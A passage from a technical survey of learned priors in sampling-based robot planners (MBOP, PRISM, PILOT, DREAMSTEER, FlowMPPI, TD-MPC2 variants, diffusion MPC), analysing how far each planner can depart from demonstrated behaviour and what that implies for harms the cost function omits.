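Step 4 is MPPI's averaging rule, with κ in place of 1/λ. The weights contain no density ratio, so noise around the cloned policy is both the proposal and the reference. Unlike standard MPPI, MBOP returns to the policy at every decision and runs only one round of sampling, so any drift from the policy comes only from the share β. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold set β to 0.2 on three tasks and to zero on the other four.

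In the swing example, suppose the policy predicts the careful 20 cm swing, the added noise has a standard deviation of 5 cm, and κ is 1. With β = 0.2, repeated decisions settle on a swing of about 11 cm, which clears the glass. MPPI with a re-centred Gaussian hits the glass by its second round.

In one of MBOP's tests, the planner had to steer a simulated four-legged robot in a new direction, using as its reference a policy cloned from a controller that walked forward. The robot could follow the new direction but kept a bias toward walking forward, which Argenson and Dulac-Arnold attribute to the cloned policy and the value network. This bias makes the planner less flexible, but a safety reference needs the same kind of influence when the objective is wrong.

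MBOP's reference differs from the demonstrator's distribution because only its centre comes from the demonstrator. The policy learns by minimizing squared error, so it predicts an average action, and the engineers choose the standard deviation of the noise around it by grid search. The best values ranged from 0.01 to 1.6 across tasks.

On two tasks, Argenson and Dulac-Arnold also discarded low-scoring episodes before cloning. They describe the benefit as slight, but on one dataset of about 25 episodes, keeping only the top 10% raised the four-legged robot's score from 115 to 973. Like Carey's selection of the best human play, this filtering is a form of quantilization, so it can make a harm up to ten times as frequent, and the planner can then multiply that frequency further.

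To measure what the cloned policy contributes, Argenson and Dulac-Arnold replaced it with a plain Gaussian. The table gives the average reward per episode. The door task, in which a simulated hand opens a door, uses a different scale from the other two.

| Task and recorded steps | Cloned policy alone | MBOP | MBOP with a plain Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped, 5,000 | 796 | 974 | 562 |
| Quadruped, 500,000 | 973 | 995 | 994 |
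| Walker, 50,000 | 616 | 775 | 87 |
| Walker, 5,000,000 | 760 | 909 | 784 |
| Door, 50,000 | 2,985 | 3,028 | −53 |
| Door, 1,000,000 | 3,004 | 2,910 | −61 |

The cloned policy made a large difference when data were scarce, and on the door task it did so at every dataset size except the smallest. With enough data, the Quadruped planner did equally well without it. The Gaussian scored higher in one case, 485 against 371, though the scores varied a lot between episodes. The logs in that case came from random actions, so the policy had no useful behaviour to copy.

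All the logs in these tests came from controllers, not people. The Quadruped and Walker logs came from a trained controller with about 70% of full performance, and the controllers behind the other logs ranged from random to expert. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold suggest that MBOP could also copy and improve on human operators who work consistently but not optimally.

### Fusing a cloned prediction with the default noise

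*PRISM* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds a cloned prior to an existing world model. It freezes the world model and trains a small network, the *action head*, on the model's encodings of the current and goal images. The head predicts a mean μ_p and a standard deviation σ_p for each number in the plan. A plan has 50 numbers on the block-pushing task and 125 on a robot-arm task.

PRISM combines this prediction with the planner's default Gaussian, which has mean zero and standard deviation one. Multiplying the two densities and rescaling the result gives another Gaussian. This is *product-of-Gaussians fusion*, and for each number its mean μ and standard deviation σ are

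μ = μ_p/(1 + σ_p²) and 1/σ² = 1 + 1/σ_p².

The planner follows the head's prediction more closely when the head's standard deviation, σ_p, is smaller. On the block-pushing task, σ_p averaged 0.53, which gives a fused mean of 78% of the head's prediction and a fused standard deviation of 0.47. If σ_p were 4.5, the fused mean would be 5% of the prediction.

The default Gaussian also depends on the recordings, because Wang and colleagues rescale the actions so that each kind of command has mean zero and standard deviation one across the dataset. The baseline they call "prior-free" therefore samples with the same mean and spread as the recorded actions, regardless of the scene. The head adds information about how actions depend on the scene and the goal.

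Fusion moves the planner away from the head's distribution before the search starts. Multiplying by the default Gaussian is equivalent to reweighting the head's samples with a cost of half the squared command and λ = 1. For a plan of 50 numbers and σ_p = 0.53, this makes some plans at least 490 times as likely as under the head alone.

PRISM then runs 30 rounds of MPPI, averaging only the 30 lowest-cost candidates in each round. The weights don't favour the head's prediction, so the predicted mean is only a starting point. The fused spread stays fixed for all 30 rounds. When the cost changes linearly, MPPI's shift per round is proportional to the square of the spread, so a spread of 0.47 reduces the shift to 22% of what it would be at the default spread. A confident head therefore slows the search's movement away from the prediction but doesn't limit where it ends. At the next decision, PRISM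 starts again from a new prediction, so the drift doesn't carry over.

Wang and colleagues tested PRISM on four simulated tasks with 32, 64 and 128 candidates per round. Each result is the average of ten runs of 50 episodes.

| Task | Source of the recordings | Success when executing the head's mean | PRISM, 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT: push a T-shaped block into place | Trained diffusion policy | 28.2% | 80.6% |
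| Cube: move a cube with a robot arm | Script | 68.0% | 82.8% |
| TwoRoom: go through a door to another room | Noisy heuristic | 75.6% | 81.8% |
| Reacher: move a two-joint arm to a target | Episodes that never met the success criterion | 7.0% | 60.0% |

PRISM beat prior-free MPPI in all twelve combinations of task and sample count, by 11.8 to 35.4 percentage points. With 32 candidates, it also beat prior-free MPPI with 128 on every task, so the head reduces the number of samples needed.

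Reacher's test goals were only 25 steps ahead of the start, whereas the recordings failed at the full task, so the planner's success there doesn't show that it far surpassed its demonstrators. On PushT, executing the head's mean reached 28.2% of the goals, so at least 52% of PRISM's attempts succeeded where the mean would have failed. Most of the planner's successes therefore came from plans that differed from the mean, and evidence that the mean is safe wouldn't automatically apply to those plans.

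Wang and colleagues also used the head to set CEM's starting distribution. On PushT with 32 candidates, success rose from 12.7% to 25.3% with fusion, and to 41.3% when CEM used only the head's mean and kept its default spread. With 128 candidates the three versions were nearly equal, at 90.7%, 92.7% and 92.7%, as would be expected if the starting distribution mainly reduces the number of samples needed. On Cube, however, success with 128 candidates was still 82.7% with fusion and 61.3% without the head, so the starting distribution can also affect which solution the search finds.

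### Uncertain demonstrations and harmful ones

To test the effect of bad demonstrations, Wang and colleagues replaced the recorded actions in some training episodes with random ones. They retrained the head but kept the world model. The table shows success with 128 candidates.

| Corrupted episodes | Average σ_p, PushT | Success, PushT | Average σ_p, Cube | Success, Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 85.4% | 0.60 | 83.0% |
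| 25% | 1.96 | 72.0% | 0.96 | 52.7% |
| 50% | 3.08 | 66.7% | 1.18 | 52.7% |
| All | 4.49 | 60.7% | 1.51 | 46.7% |
| No head | – | 58.8% | – | 48.2% |

The head's uncertainty rose as the data got worse, so the planner gave its prediction less weight. With fully random labels, the success rate was close to that of the planner without a head. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the default Gaussian with the head's prediction instead of multiplying the two. With half the PushT episodes corrupted and 32 candidates, replacing the Gaussian succeeded in 45% of attempts, compared with 62% for multiplying them.

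This protects against unpredictable demonstrations, but not against harmful ones that are predictable. If every demonstrator reaches straight through the place where the glass stands, the actions are easy to predict, so the head outputs a small σ_p and the planner follows the prior closely.

Fusion can also make good demonstrations less useful when they vary. In the earlier example, half the people pass 20 cm to the left of the glass and half 20 cm to the right, and they hit it 0.26% of the time. A single Gaussian fitted to both groups is centred on the glass with a standard deviation of 20.6 cm, and 23% of its draws hit the glass. If these swings make up the whole dataset, the default Gaussian has the same mean and standard deviation. Fusing the two Gaussians reduces the standard deviation to 14.6 cm and raises the share of draws that hit the glass to 32%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge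 that fusion may discard the structure of data that contain several distinct solutions.

### Policies that only start the search

Some recent planners take their prior from a *vision-language-action policy* (VLA), a large network that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Engineers usually train such a policy on a large robot dataset and then fine-tune it on a few demonstrations of the target task.

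In *PILOT*, Liu, Cui and Desingh (2026) used the VLA π₀ on a real robot arm that had to put cups, bowls and a pencil case into containers. They fine-tuned π₀ and a video model on the same 40 expert demonstrations, ten per task. The video model generated images of intermediate stages as goals for the planner. At each decision, π₀ proposed a short plan, which CEM used as the mean of its first Gaussian.

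| Method | Success in 80 trials |
|---|---|
| π₀ alone | 13.8% |
| CEM with intermediate pictures, no policy | 55.0% |
| CEM with intermediate pictures, started from π₀ | 68.8% |
| CEM aiming directly at the final picture, no policy | 0% |

Adding π₀ gave a net gain of 11 successes in 80 trials, eight of which came from the pencil case. Liu and colleagues used the policy only as the initial mean so that CEM could move away from it when the world model predicted something better. This suits a weak policy. In simulated block pushing, one version of π₀ completed only 3.3% of medium-length tasks by itself, yet starting from it raised the planner's estimated maximum success rate from 34% to 48%. If this policy were instead the reference distribution, the planner would have to stay close to it and would probably fail most of the time.

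On identical simulated problems, CEM started from π₀ needed four rounds to reach the cost that ordinary CEM reached in ten, and its final cost was 24% lower. Starting from π₀ helps the planner find low-cost plans but does nothing to keep it near the policy.

PiJEPA, a navigation planner from *Policy-Guided World Model Planning for Language-Conditioned Visual Navigation* (2026), starts MPPI in a similar way. It draws several action sequences from a fine-tuned Octo policy and uses their mean and spread for the first round. MPPI then refines the sequences over further rounds. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the policy receives the written instruction, while the planner's cost comes from the goal image. If someone tells the robot to go round a flower bed, only the starting distribution reflects the request, and later rounds can move the route back through the flowers if that brings the predicted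 image closer to the goal.

A starting distribution can be built without a policy. DexLatentWorld, by Mohan and colleagues, starts CEM from a Gaussian fitted to human hand movements and uses the same Gaussian for every scene. The recordings also contain limited evidence of careful movement around obstacles. Mohan and colleagues added one to five stationary objects to each scene after recording and placed them outside the area the hand moved through, so the people recorded never had to avoid them.

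For tests in simulated kitchens, Mohan and colleagues adapted their world model and refitted the starting Gaussian to recordings of a robot hand moving along random paths, so the prior no longer came from people. The system succeeded in 90% of reaching tasks, 92% of grasping tasks and 60% of placing tasks. With the original human Gaussian, a real robot hand succeeded in 86% of 50 trials on other tasks. Readers therefore can't tell from success rates alone whether a prior came from people.

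In the kitchen tests, the planner ran four rounds of 64 candidates and executed the best-scoring candidate across all rounds. As with the touch-sensing arm, refitting between rounds removes the bound that a single batch of 256 draws would give. Without refitting, however, the planner would have to find a good 160-number plan by random shooting.

### Choosing among a policy's own samples

*DREAMSTEER* (2026) comes closest to executing one of N draws. It samples short action sequences, called *chunks*, from a frozen VLA, predicts their outcomes with a world model and ranks them with a second network that scores progress on the written instruction. Liu and colleagues point out that it doesn't refine the samples. On four real-robot benchmarks with unfamiliar objects, success rose from 23.75% with the policy alone to 66.25%.

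If every candidate came from the policy, the best-of-N bound would apply directly to each chunk, no matter how badly the ranking network performed. The bounds' factors could still multiply over successive chunks.

DREAMSTEER also adds a small set of predefined arm movements to the candidates, which the bound does not cover. These movements are available at every decision, so if one of them goes through the glass, the ranking network could choose it every time, even if the policy would almost never produce it. An engineer can check a short list in advance, but whether a movement is harmful depends on what is in the arm's path.

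Relying only on a policy's samples can also reduce performance. Man, Chen and Guo (2026), in *Exploring Temporal Context-Aware Physical Grounding in Latent World Models*, mixed samples from a learned diffusion prior with samples from CEM's Gaussian. On block pushing, success was 79% with Gaussian samples only, 87% when a fifth of the candidates came from the prior, and 61% when all of them did. On a cube-moving task, every mixture they tried reached 100%, including the one with only prior samples.

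Their comparison of the two tasks suggests a reason. Objects in the block-pushing tests had to move about five times as far as in the examples used to train the prior, whereas objects in the cube tests moved about three-quarters as far. A planner can safely stay close to recorded behaviour when the recordings cover the task. Otherwise it has to extrapolate, and the recordings provide little information about the harm that might do.

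### Whose behaviour each prior copies

| System | Behaviour copied | Role of the prior | What the robot executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBOP | Trained and random controllers | Centre of the proposal and reference, renewed at each decision | A weighted average |
| PRISM with MPPI, simulated | A trained policy, a script, a heuristic and unsuccessful episodes | Starting mean, with a spread that stays fixed | A weighted average |
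| PRISM with MPPI, real robots | People operating the robots remotely | Starting mean, with a spread that stays fixed | A weighted average |
| PILOT | 40 expert demonstrations and π₀'s earlier training data | Starting mean | The mean of the last Gaussian |
| PiJEPA | The data used to train and fine-tune Octo | Starting mean and spread | A plan refined by MPPI |
| DREAMSTEER | The VLA's training data | Proposal and reference, alongside predefined movements | One candidate, unchanged |
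| DexLatentWorld, kitchen tests | A robot hand moving at random | Starting mean and spread | The cheapest candidate from any round |
| DexLatentWorld, real robot | Recorded human hands | Starting mean and spread | The cheapest candidate, or no movement |

PRISM's strongest evidence comes from simulation, where none of the demonstrations came from people. In real-robot trials with human demonstrations, the prior raised successes from 10 to 14 out of 40 on block pushing and from 12 to 18 out of 40 on moving a cube. Wang and colleagues say more trials are needed to establish how large and reliable these gains are.

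The systems that use human recordings mostly use them as a starting point. MBOP returns to its cloned policy throughout planning, but its tests used artificial controllers rather than human recordings. Whether a cloned policy inherits its demonstrators' safety is a separate question, which matters most for planners like MBOP and DREAMSTEER because they draw on the policy throughout their search.

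### What the experiments measured

These experiments mainly compare task success for a given number of samples or amount of planning time. None of the results above includes harm that the cost function omits. DREAMSTEER also improved instruction-following accuracy from 38.75% to 56.25%, but a robot can follow an instruction correctly and still break something while doing so.

Two of the planners do penalize unwanted effects. When the simulated hand in DexLatentWorld has to reach a position, the cost penalizes any predicted motion in the rest of the scene. This could protect a glass if the world model predicts that the glass will move. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold added penalties to keep a cart on one side of its track and a walking robot's torso below a certain height. The walker stayed below the limit nearly 80% of the time. In both cases at least some of the protection comes from the cost,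 so the results don't show how the prior would affect a harm that the cost doesn't penalize.

A small change to the MBOP test would measure how well a limit respected by the demonstrator survives the planner's search. An engineer could record a controller that always keeps the walker below the height limit, clone it, leave the limit out of the planner's cost, and measure the rate of violations at different values of κ, β and the noise level. Repeating the test with a plain Gaussian in place of the cloned policy would show how much of the compliance came from that policy.

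Such a test would also need many episodes. Even if all 6,000 episodes in PRISM's main simulations with the prior had been harmless, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harm would be 0.05%. For PILOT's 80 real-robot trials, the limit would be 3.7%.

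## Priors trained on the cost or on the planner's own output

Many priors described as "learned" in planning papers are trained without demonstrations. Instead, a network is trained to produce low-cost plans or to copy plans that the planner has already chosen. These *objective-trained priors* store the results of earlier optimization in a form that is quick to sample from. They make search faster, but they provide no independent evidence about harms that the cost function omits.

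### Flows trained on the planning cost

A *normalizing flow* is an invertible neural network that turns Gaussian noise into samples from a more flexible distribution. Suppose again that half the people pass 20 cm to the left of the glass and half 20 cm to the right, which a single Gaussian fits badly. A flow can fit both groups by stretching the middle of the noise. If it stretches the middle 0.0065 standard deviations over the 12 cm where the hand would hit the glass, 0.26% of draws land there, the same rate as for the people.

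Because the network is invertible, an engineer can compute the density of any plan V exactly:

log h(V) = log p(z) − log |det(∂V/∂z)|,

where z is the noise that produces V, p is the Gaussian density, and the last term measures how much the network stretches volume around z.

A flow can represent human behaviour, but only if its training data contain some. Power and Berenson (2022), in *Variational Inference MPC using Normalizing Flows and Out-of-Distribution Projection*, trained theirs on obstacle maps, starting points and goals, without demonstrations. Each round of training has four steps:

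1. Draw plans from the flow for a given map, start and goal.
2. Simulate the plans and compute their costs J.
3. Weight each plan by exp(−J/α)/h(V), where α acts as a temperature.
4. Adjust the network to make the heavily weighted plans more likely.

Dividing by h(V) cancels the flow's current density, so training pushes the flow toward a distribution set by the cost, proportional to exp(−J/α), whatever it produced before. Power and Berenson's cost sums distances from the goal and adds 10,000 for every time step in collision. Even though they raise α to 500 during training, one step in collision multiplies a plan's target density by e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. Hitting a glass that is missing from the obstacle map doesn't lower the density, because the cost doesn't count it as a collision.

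The FlowMPPI planner draws half its candidates from the flow at every decision and half from Gaussian noise around the nominal plan. It penalizes the flow samples based on their distance from the nominal plan, then averages all the candidates with MPPI's weights. The flow finds routes to the goal, and the noise makes small improvements to them. Small improvements are hard to make through the flow because a small change in its input z can change the plan a lot. The weights don't divide by the flow's density, so the flow is part of the reference distribution as well as the proposal.

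Power and Berenson trained FlowMPPI on a simulated quadrotor among spherical obstacles only, then tested it in rooms joined by narrow passages. With 1,024 candidates per decision, standard MPPI succeeded in 27% of 100 random environments, an improved version of CEM in 63%, and FlowMPPI in 84%. A further version reached 93% by adjusting the flow's encoding of the map so that it resembled a familiar environment and led the flow to plans with low cost in the real one. These large gains are in avoiding obstacles that the cost function penalizes.

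Sacks and Boots (2022), in *Learning Sampling Distributions for Model Predictive Control*, move the whole search into the flow's noise space. During an episode, the planner keeps the flow fixed and uses MPPI's averaging rule to shift the mean of the Gaussian noise that enters it. After the episode, they train the flow so that this search achieves lower costs across many environments. They also train a *shift model* to carry the noise distribution forward to the next decision, because the components of the noise vector z don't correspond to separate time steps.

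In a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach a goal around a pole, their method succeeded in 84% of runs with 1,024 candidates, compared with 81% for FlowMPPI and 78% for MPPI. Each setting had 32 runs, so each method beat the next by a single run. The differences were much clearer with 16 candidates, where the success rates were about 60%, 25% and 16% in the same order.

When a planner searches in noise space, a safety engineer could calculate how far the search has moved from the original plan distribution. The volume terms cancel when two distributions pass through the same flow, so density ratios between plans equal density ratios between the corresponding noise. If the search moves the noise mean by two standard deviations, the KL divergence from the original plan distribution is exactly 2 nats, however complicated the flow. This would also hold for a flow fitted to demonstrations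 by careful people. Sacks and Boots cite earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues that used expert demonstrations, so the same kind of network can be trained on demonstrations as well as on the cost or the planner's own output.

### Policies trained on reward

TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2024) jointly learns its world model, its policy and the scores its planner uses while a simulated robot practises. Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*. A *value function* Q estimates the total future reward after an action, and training adjusts the policy to choose actions with high Q. The planner takes some candidate plans from this policy and the rest from a broad Gaussian. It scores each plan by its predicted reward plus the value at its end, then refines the Gaussian with MPPI.

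The objective therefore affects both the candidates and their scores. If the reward omits the glass, the scoring favours plans that pass through it, and the policy learns to propose more of them.

This design has a known weakness that concerns learning rather than harm. The planner's actions generate the training data, but the value function has to predict what happens when the policy acts. If the two behave differently, the value function must judge actions that seldom occur in its data, and its errors then mislead the planner. Serra-Gomez and colleagues address this *policy mismatch* by training the policy to maximize

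E_π[Q] − b · KL(π‖p),

where π is the policy, p is a second network that copies the planner's action distribution, and b sets the strength of the penalty. With b = 0 the policy objective is TD-MPC2's. As b grows without limit, the policy only copies the planner, as in an earlier method called BMPC. The table gives the average return on a set of simulated humanoid tasks, using the middle half of the results from five runs per task.

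| Policy training | Average return |
|---|---|
| Reward only (TD-MPC2) | 255 |
| b = 0.1 | 532 |
| b = 1 | 723 |
| b = 9 | 744 |
| Copying only (BMPC) | 590 |

The penalty clearly helps, but it constrains the policy, not the planner. If the planner finds a high-reward plan that goes through the glass, the penalty pulls the policy toward that plan.

### Copying the planner's better plans

Several later methods also choose which of the planner's past plans the policy should copy, or improve on those plans before copying them.

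*GEM-MPC* (Serra-Gomez and Moerland, 2026) trains one policy to clone the planner and another to explore near it. Each policy supplies candidates to its own MPPI search, and the robot follows whichever resulting plan scores higher. A filter keeps a stored plan only if the current value function assigns its first action a value at least as high, on an exponential scale, as that of typical actions from the cloning policy. The share of stored plans that pass falls to about 20% during training. On 14 humanoid tasks with five runs each, GEM-MPC scored 762.5 and trained in 9.2 hours, compared with 728.0 and 14.0 hours for the adaptive-prior method. The confidence intervals for the scores overlap almost completely, so the time saving is better supported than the higher score.

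The filter is sensible when old plans are merely worse, but it would also remove caution that the reward doesn't measure. If an engineer added recordings of careful 20 cm swings to the store, the filter would reject them once the learned value function scored shorter swings higher.

*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) presents PL-MPC, which weights actions by the total reward their episode earned instead of by predictions. An episode one standard deviation above the median counts about 2.7 times as much as a median one, and the weight is capped at ten. PL-MPC also lowers a plan's score when the value networks give differing estimates for its final state. Its average score was higher than that of the method it extends on eight of 13 humanoid tasks and lower on the other five. The largest gain was on a hard balancing task, from 98 to 387, but the standard deviation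 across runs was 255.

Using observed rewards can correct a mistaken value function, but not a mistaken reward. Boyalakuntla and colleagues give an example from HumanoidBench, a benchmark on which they tested PL-MPC. The benchmark rewards the robot for every step it stays upright, so a policy can collect a substantial return by standing still without completing the task. Weighting by return would teach the policy to copy such episodes whenever they scored above the median.

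SWAN, which Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Fast World Planner*, copies whole plans rather than first actions. Its training target is the planner's final distribution multiplied by exp(A/λ), where A is a rescaled measure of how far a plan's predicted return exceeds the planner's average. The target therefore favours high-return plans more strongly than the planner does. Kong and colleagues prove that the exact target's expected return, as estimated by the learned world model and value function, is never lower than that of the planner's distribution. In tests on 31 simulated tasks with three runs each, SWAN scored higher on average than its MPPI-based competitors in all three groups of tasks, using four rounds of refinement to their eight. On humanoid tasks, for example, it scored 688, compared with 604 for the adaptive-prior method.

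SWAN also limits how far the policy may move from the planner, but the limit is a running average of the policy's recent divergence, so it grows if the policy drifts further away. This keeps training steady without holding the policy within a fixed distance of an original distribution.

### How the loop absorbs errors in the cost

In all these methods, the planner lowers the cost, the policy learns from the planner, and the next search uses the policy. A planner that returns to a fixed policy at each decision loses the changes that refinement made to the reference during the previous search. These methods preserve those changes because the policy has learned from the planner.

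Suppose, as an idealization, that the planner reweights the policy's distribution exactly and the next policy copies the result exactly. The cycles then add up as rounds of exact refinement do, so n cycles at temperature λ have the same effect as a single search from the first policy at temperature λ/n.

We can apply this to the swing example with the same cost and temperature as before, making the generous assumption that the first policy matches careful people, who swing 20 cm on average. The hand still needs 6 cm to clear the glass. Each search applies the full KL penalty for leaving the current policy.

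| Search | Average swing | Chance of hitting the glass | Bound 1/Z relative to current policy | KL from current policy | KL from careful people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | 13% | 77 | 2.1 nats | 2.1 nats |
| 2 | 6.7 cm | 41% | 4.6 | 0.48 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 5 cm | 66% | 2.2 | 0.19 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 4 cm | 81% | 1.7 | 0.09 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 cm | 99.7% | 1.1 | 0.009 | 7.4 |

By the tenth search, the policy nearly always breaks the glass. The planner makes no plan more than 1.1 times as likely as this policy does, and the divergence between them is almost zero. Both bounds are correct, but they only limit how far the planner is from the current policy. An engineer who monitored only that distance would see what looked like steady improvement.

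Serra-Gomez and Moerland use the same mathematics for the opposite purpose. The free-energy bound caps the planner's expected return minus its KL penalty. A reference that seldom produces high-return plans lowers this cap, so they filter the stored plans to raise it. This improves performance when the return is accurate, but if the return omits a harm, it weakens one of the restraints on the planner. Raising the cap also raises Z, which makes the ratio bound look tighter.

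The same problem applies to any error in the cost. If a plan's cost is too low by e, each cycle multiplies the plan's relative density by an extra exp(e/λ). At λ = 1, an error of one unit makes the plan about 22,000 times as likely after ten cycles, relative to accurately scored plans, as it would otherwise be. A KL penalty toward the resulting policy then penalizes the planner for avoiding that plan.

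This can make a later correction less effective. Suppose that, after the tenth cycle, somebody notices the broken glasses and adds a penalty for hitting them. A penalty of about 6.6 units would reduce the chance of a collision in the next search to only one half with the current policy as the reference, compared with 0.02% with careful people as the reference.

Real systems don't follow this calculation exactly, because their policies copy the planner imperfectly, their planners keep exploring with broad noise, and actuator limits or other costs can stop the drift. But they usually also lack the example's careful starting point. GEM-MPC, for instance, follows TD-MPC2 in collecting its first data with random actions, so any unmodelled caution in the final policy would be accidental.

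### Where staying close to past plans helps

Researchers designed these priors to save computation and stabilize learning, so it would be unfair to judge their experiments as failed attempts at a quantilizer. The humanoid results suggest that the priors serve their purpose. Tying the policy to the planner keeps the policy near actions in the value function's training data, which reduces one source of error in the planner's scores. This can prevent some accidents, such as a fall caused by a large overestimate of an action's value, if the reward penalizes falling.

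Priors trained on the cost can also steer samples away from hazards that engineers have penalized in it. FlowMPPI's flow learns to propose routes around mapped obstacles, so the planner is more likely to find one with the samples it has. If someone adds the glass to the map, the same training helps the planner avoid hitting it.

Past plans can also provide evidence about unmodelled harm if people inspect what happened when a robot executed them. Suppose an engineer freezes a reward-trained policy, has it make 10,000 independent reaches in representative kitchens, and finds no damage of any kind. The 95% upper limit on its rate of harm is then about 0.03%, and a planner that executes one of ten complete plans drawn from that policy has a limit of about 0.3% in similar kitchens. This evidence comes from the inspections rather than the reward, and it applies only to the frozen policy, so a method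 that keeps training would need new trials after each update.

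## Diffusion-model priors

When half the people in a set of recordings pass left of a glass and half pass right, a single Gaussian fitted to their movements is centred on the glass. *Diffusion models*, networks that turn random noise into realistic data through a series of small corrections, can represent both groups of movements. Roboticists train them on recorded trajectories and use them as priors in planners.

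### From noise to a trajectory

During training, an engineer blends each recorded trajectory x₀ with standard Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ᾱ_t falls from near one to near zero as the step number t rises. A network receives the noisy trajectory and the step number, and learns to predict the noise. Removing the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean trajectory.

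To generate a new trajectory, the sampler starts from pure noise. At each step it estimates the clean trajectory, moves part of the way toward the estimate, and usually adds a little fresh noise.

The swing example shows how the sampler ends up on one side of the glass. People swing about 20 cm to the left or right, with a spread of 5 cm. Suppose the current noisy value is 5 cm to the right. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 100 cm, this value gives almost no information about the side, and the best estimate of the clean swing is 0.2 cm to the right. With 10 cm of noise, the best estimate is 11.6 cm to the right. Early estimates lie between the two groups, but the sampler moves only slightly toward them, and later estimates move toward one side. With a perfect network and enough steps, the samples would hit the glass 0.26% of the time, as people do.

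*Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC* (Marquez Julbe, Nubert and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model to imitate a numerical solver that controls a seven-joint arm. The paper compares this model, which can represent several solutions, with ordinary least-squares regression, which learns their average even when that average is infeasible. The diffusion model ran at 250 decisions a second on the real arm, more than 70 times as fast as the solver. However, fresh samples could switch between solutions from one decision to the next and make the arm jerk. Steering each sample toward the previous plan reduced this problem.

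### Choosing among samples

If a planner draws N trajectories from the diffusion model and executes one unchanged, the model's distribution is the reference, and the usual bound for executing one of N draws applies.

Marquez Julbe and colleagues rank their samples by the solver's cost and constraints. When the robot can't estimate the cost reliably, they group similar samples and draw from the largest group. This discards many rare samples, which often come from failed denoising or poor solutions in the training data. If the largest group holds half the distribution, its trajectories become about twice as likely. Selecting typical samples this way departs much less from the reference distribution than a long search for the lowest cost.

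*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022) introduced Diffuser, a planner that denoises a whole trajectory of states and actions at once. Even without guidance, it can join pieces of different recordings into a route that appears in none of them. This helps with unfamiliar tasks, but the new route can be unsafe even if each piece was safe in its original recording. For example, a person may carry a full cup slowly and an empty one quickly, and a model that can't distinguish the two cups could plan to move the full one quickly.

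### Pushing each step along a gradient

Diffuser can also steer trajectories while it denoises them. Huang, Balim and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, use the same approach to control a four-legged robot. Their planner, Diffusion-MPC, aims for the distribution

π(τ) ∝ p_θ(τ) · exp(λR(τ)) · 1{τ ∈ C},

where p_θ is the diffusion model, R is the predicted reward of trajectory τ, and the last factor is one if τ satisfies the constraints C and zero otherwise. Here λ is the strength of the steering, so it works like the inverse of MPPI's temperature. The planner repeats four steps:

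1. Denoise the trajectory by one step.
2. Move it a little in the direction that raises R fastest.
3. Project it onto the constraints, for example by clipping joint angles to their allowed range.
4. Reset its first state to the robot's current state.

When the denoising is complete, the planner executes the best-scoring of several candidates.

The formula for π uses the diffusion model as the reference distribution, but the algorithm only approximates π. Early in denoising, a noisy trajectory carries little information about the final one, so exact sampling would apply only weak guidance. Step 2 instead uses the gradient at the noisy trajectory, which can make the guidance much too strong.

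A Gaussian version of the swing example shows how large the error can be. Suppose careful people swing 20 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the reward rises by 0.4 for every centimetre the swing gets shorter. Exact reweighting at λ = 1 moves the mean to 10 cm. Guided denoising moves it twice as far, to 0 cm, even with a perfect network and many small steps, when distances are measured in units of 5 cm. The chance of hitting the glass is then 88% instead of 21%, and the KL divergence from careful people is 8 nats instead of 2. Halving the guidance would fix this example, but in general the right correction depends on the data and the reward. For body height, Huang and colleagues reduce the problem by training a network to predict the clean trajectory's reward from the noisy trajectory.

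The projection in step 3 can also move a trajectory outside the model's support. Huang and colleagues tested constraints beyond their demonstrations. The table gives the average penalties from their simulations, where lower is better.

| Objective | One sample | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | One sample with gradient | One sample with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low joint speed | 0.973 | 0.752 | 0.743 | 0.762 | 0.553 |
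| Rear legs near extension | 0.484 | 0.348 | 0.343 | 0.296 | 0.183 |
| Balance | 0.768 | 0.663 | 0.650 | 0.562 | 0.662 |
| Low energy use | 0.825 | 0.664 | 0.626 | 0.519 | 0.700 |

Most of the benefit of ranking came from the first ten samples. Ranking 100 samples instead of ten reduced the penalties only slightly, but it raised the limit on the increase in a harm's probability from 10 times to 100 times. The gradient did better than the best of 100 samples on three of these four objectives, but it has no comparable limit.

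On the real robot, the planner lowered the body from 25 cm to 18 cm, although the training data contained no transition between those heights. That data came from a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues then retrained the model on the planner's highest-return trajectories, which raised the share of successful simulated runs at one metre per second from 18% to 99%. Because these trajectories were selected by return, the retrained model is partly an objective-trained prior.

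### Searching over the input noise

A third kind of planner leaves the denoising network and its steps unchanged, and searches for noise that leads to a good trajectory. Once every random number in the sampler is fixed, denoising becomes a deterministic function,

x₀ = G(u; c),

where u contains the initial noise and all the noise added later, and c is the context, such as the robot's surroundings. If u comes from a standard Gaussian, the outputs follow the model's distribution exactly.

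This gives the planner a useful property. Let p be the standard Gaussian density over u, q the density the planner uses instead, and r(u) = q(u)/p(u) their ratio. Let h and f be the resulting densities of trajectories. Then

f(x)/h(x) = E_p[r(u) | G(u; c) = x].

The density ratio of a trajectory is thus the average ratio of all the inputs that produce it. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so if no input becomes more than C times as likely, no trajectory does either. The KL divergence equals the average of r log r under p. Because r log r is a convex function, averaging r over groups of inputs can only lower that figure, which gives

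KL(f‖h) ≤ KL(q‖p).

For the invertible flows that Sacks and Boots search, the divergence from the reference is the same whether it is measured on the inputs or the outputs. In a diffusion sampler with noise at every step, many inputs can produce the same trajectory, so the outputs may stay closer to the reference than the inputs do.

Gaussian noise in motor commands describes random twitching, but as the input to a diffusion model trained on demonstrations by careful people, it represents how those people move, to the extent that the model has learned this. An engineer can also calculate the bound from Gaussian densities alone, without computing how likely the diffusion model is to produce a given trajectory.

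### How moving the noise spends the bound

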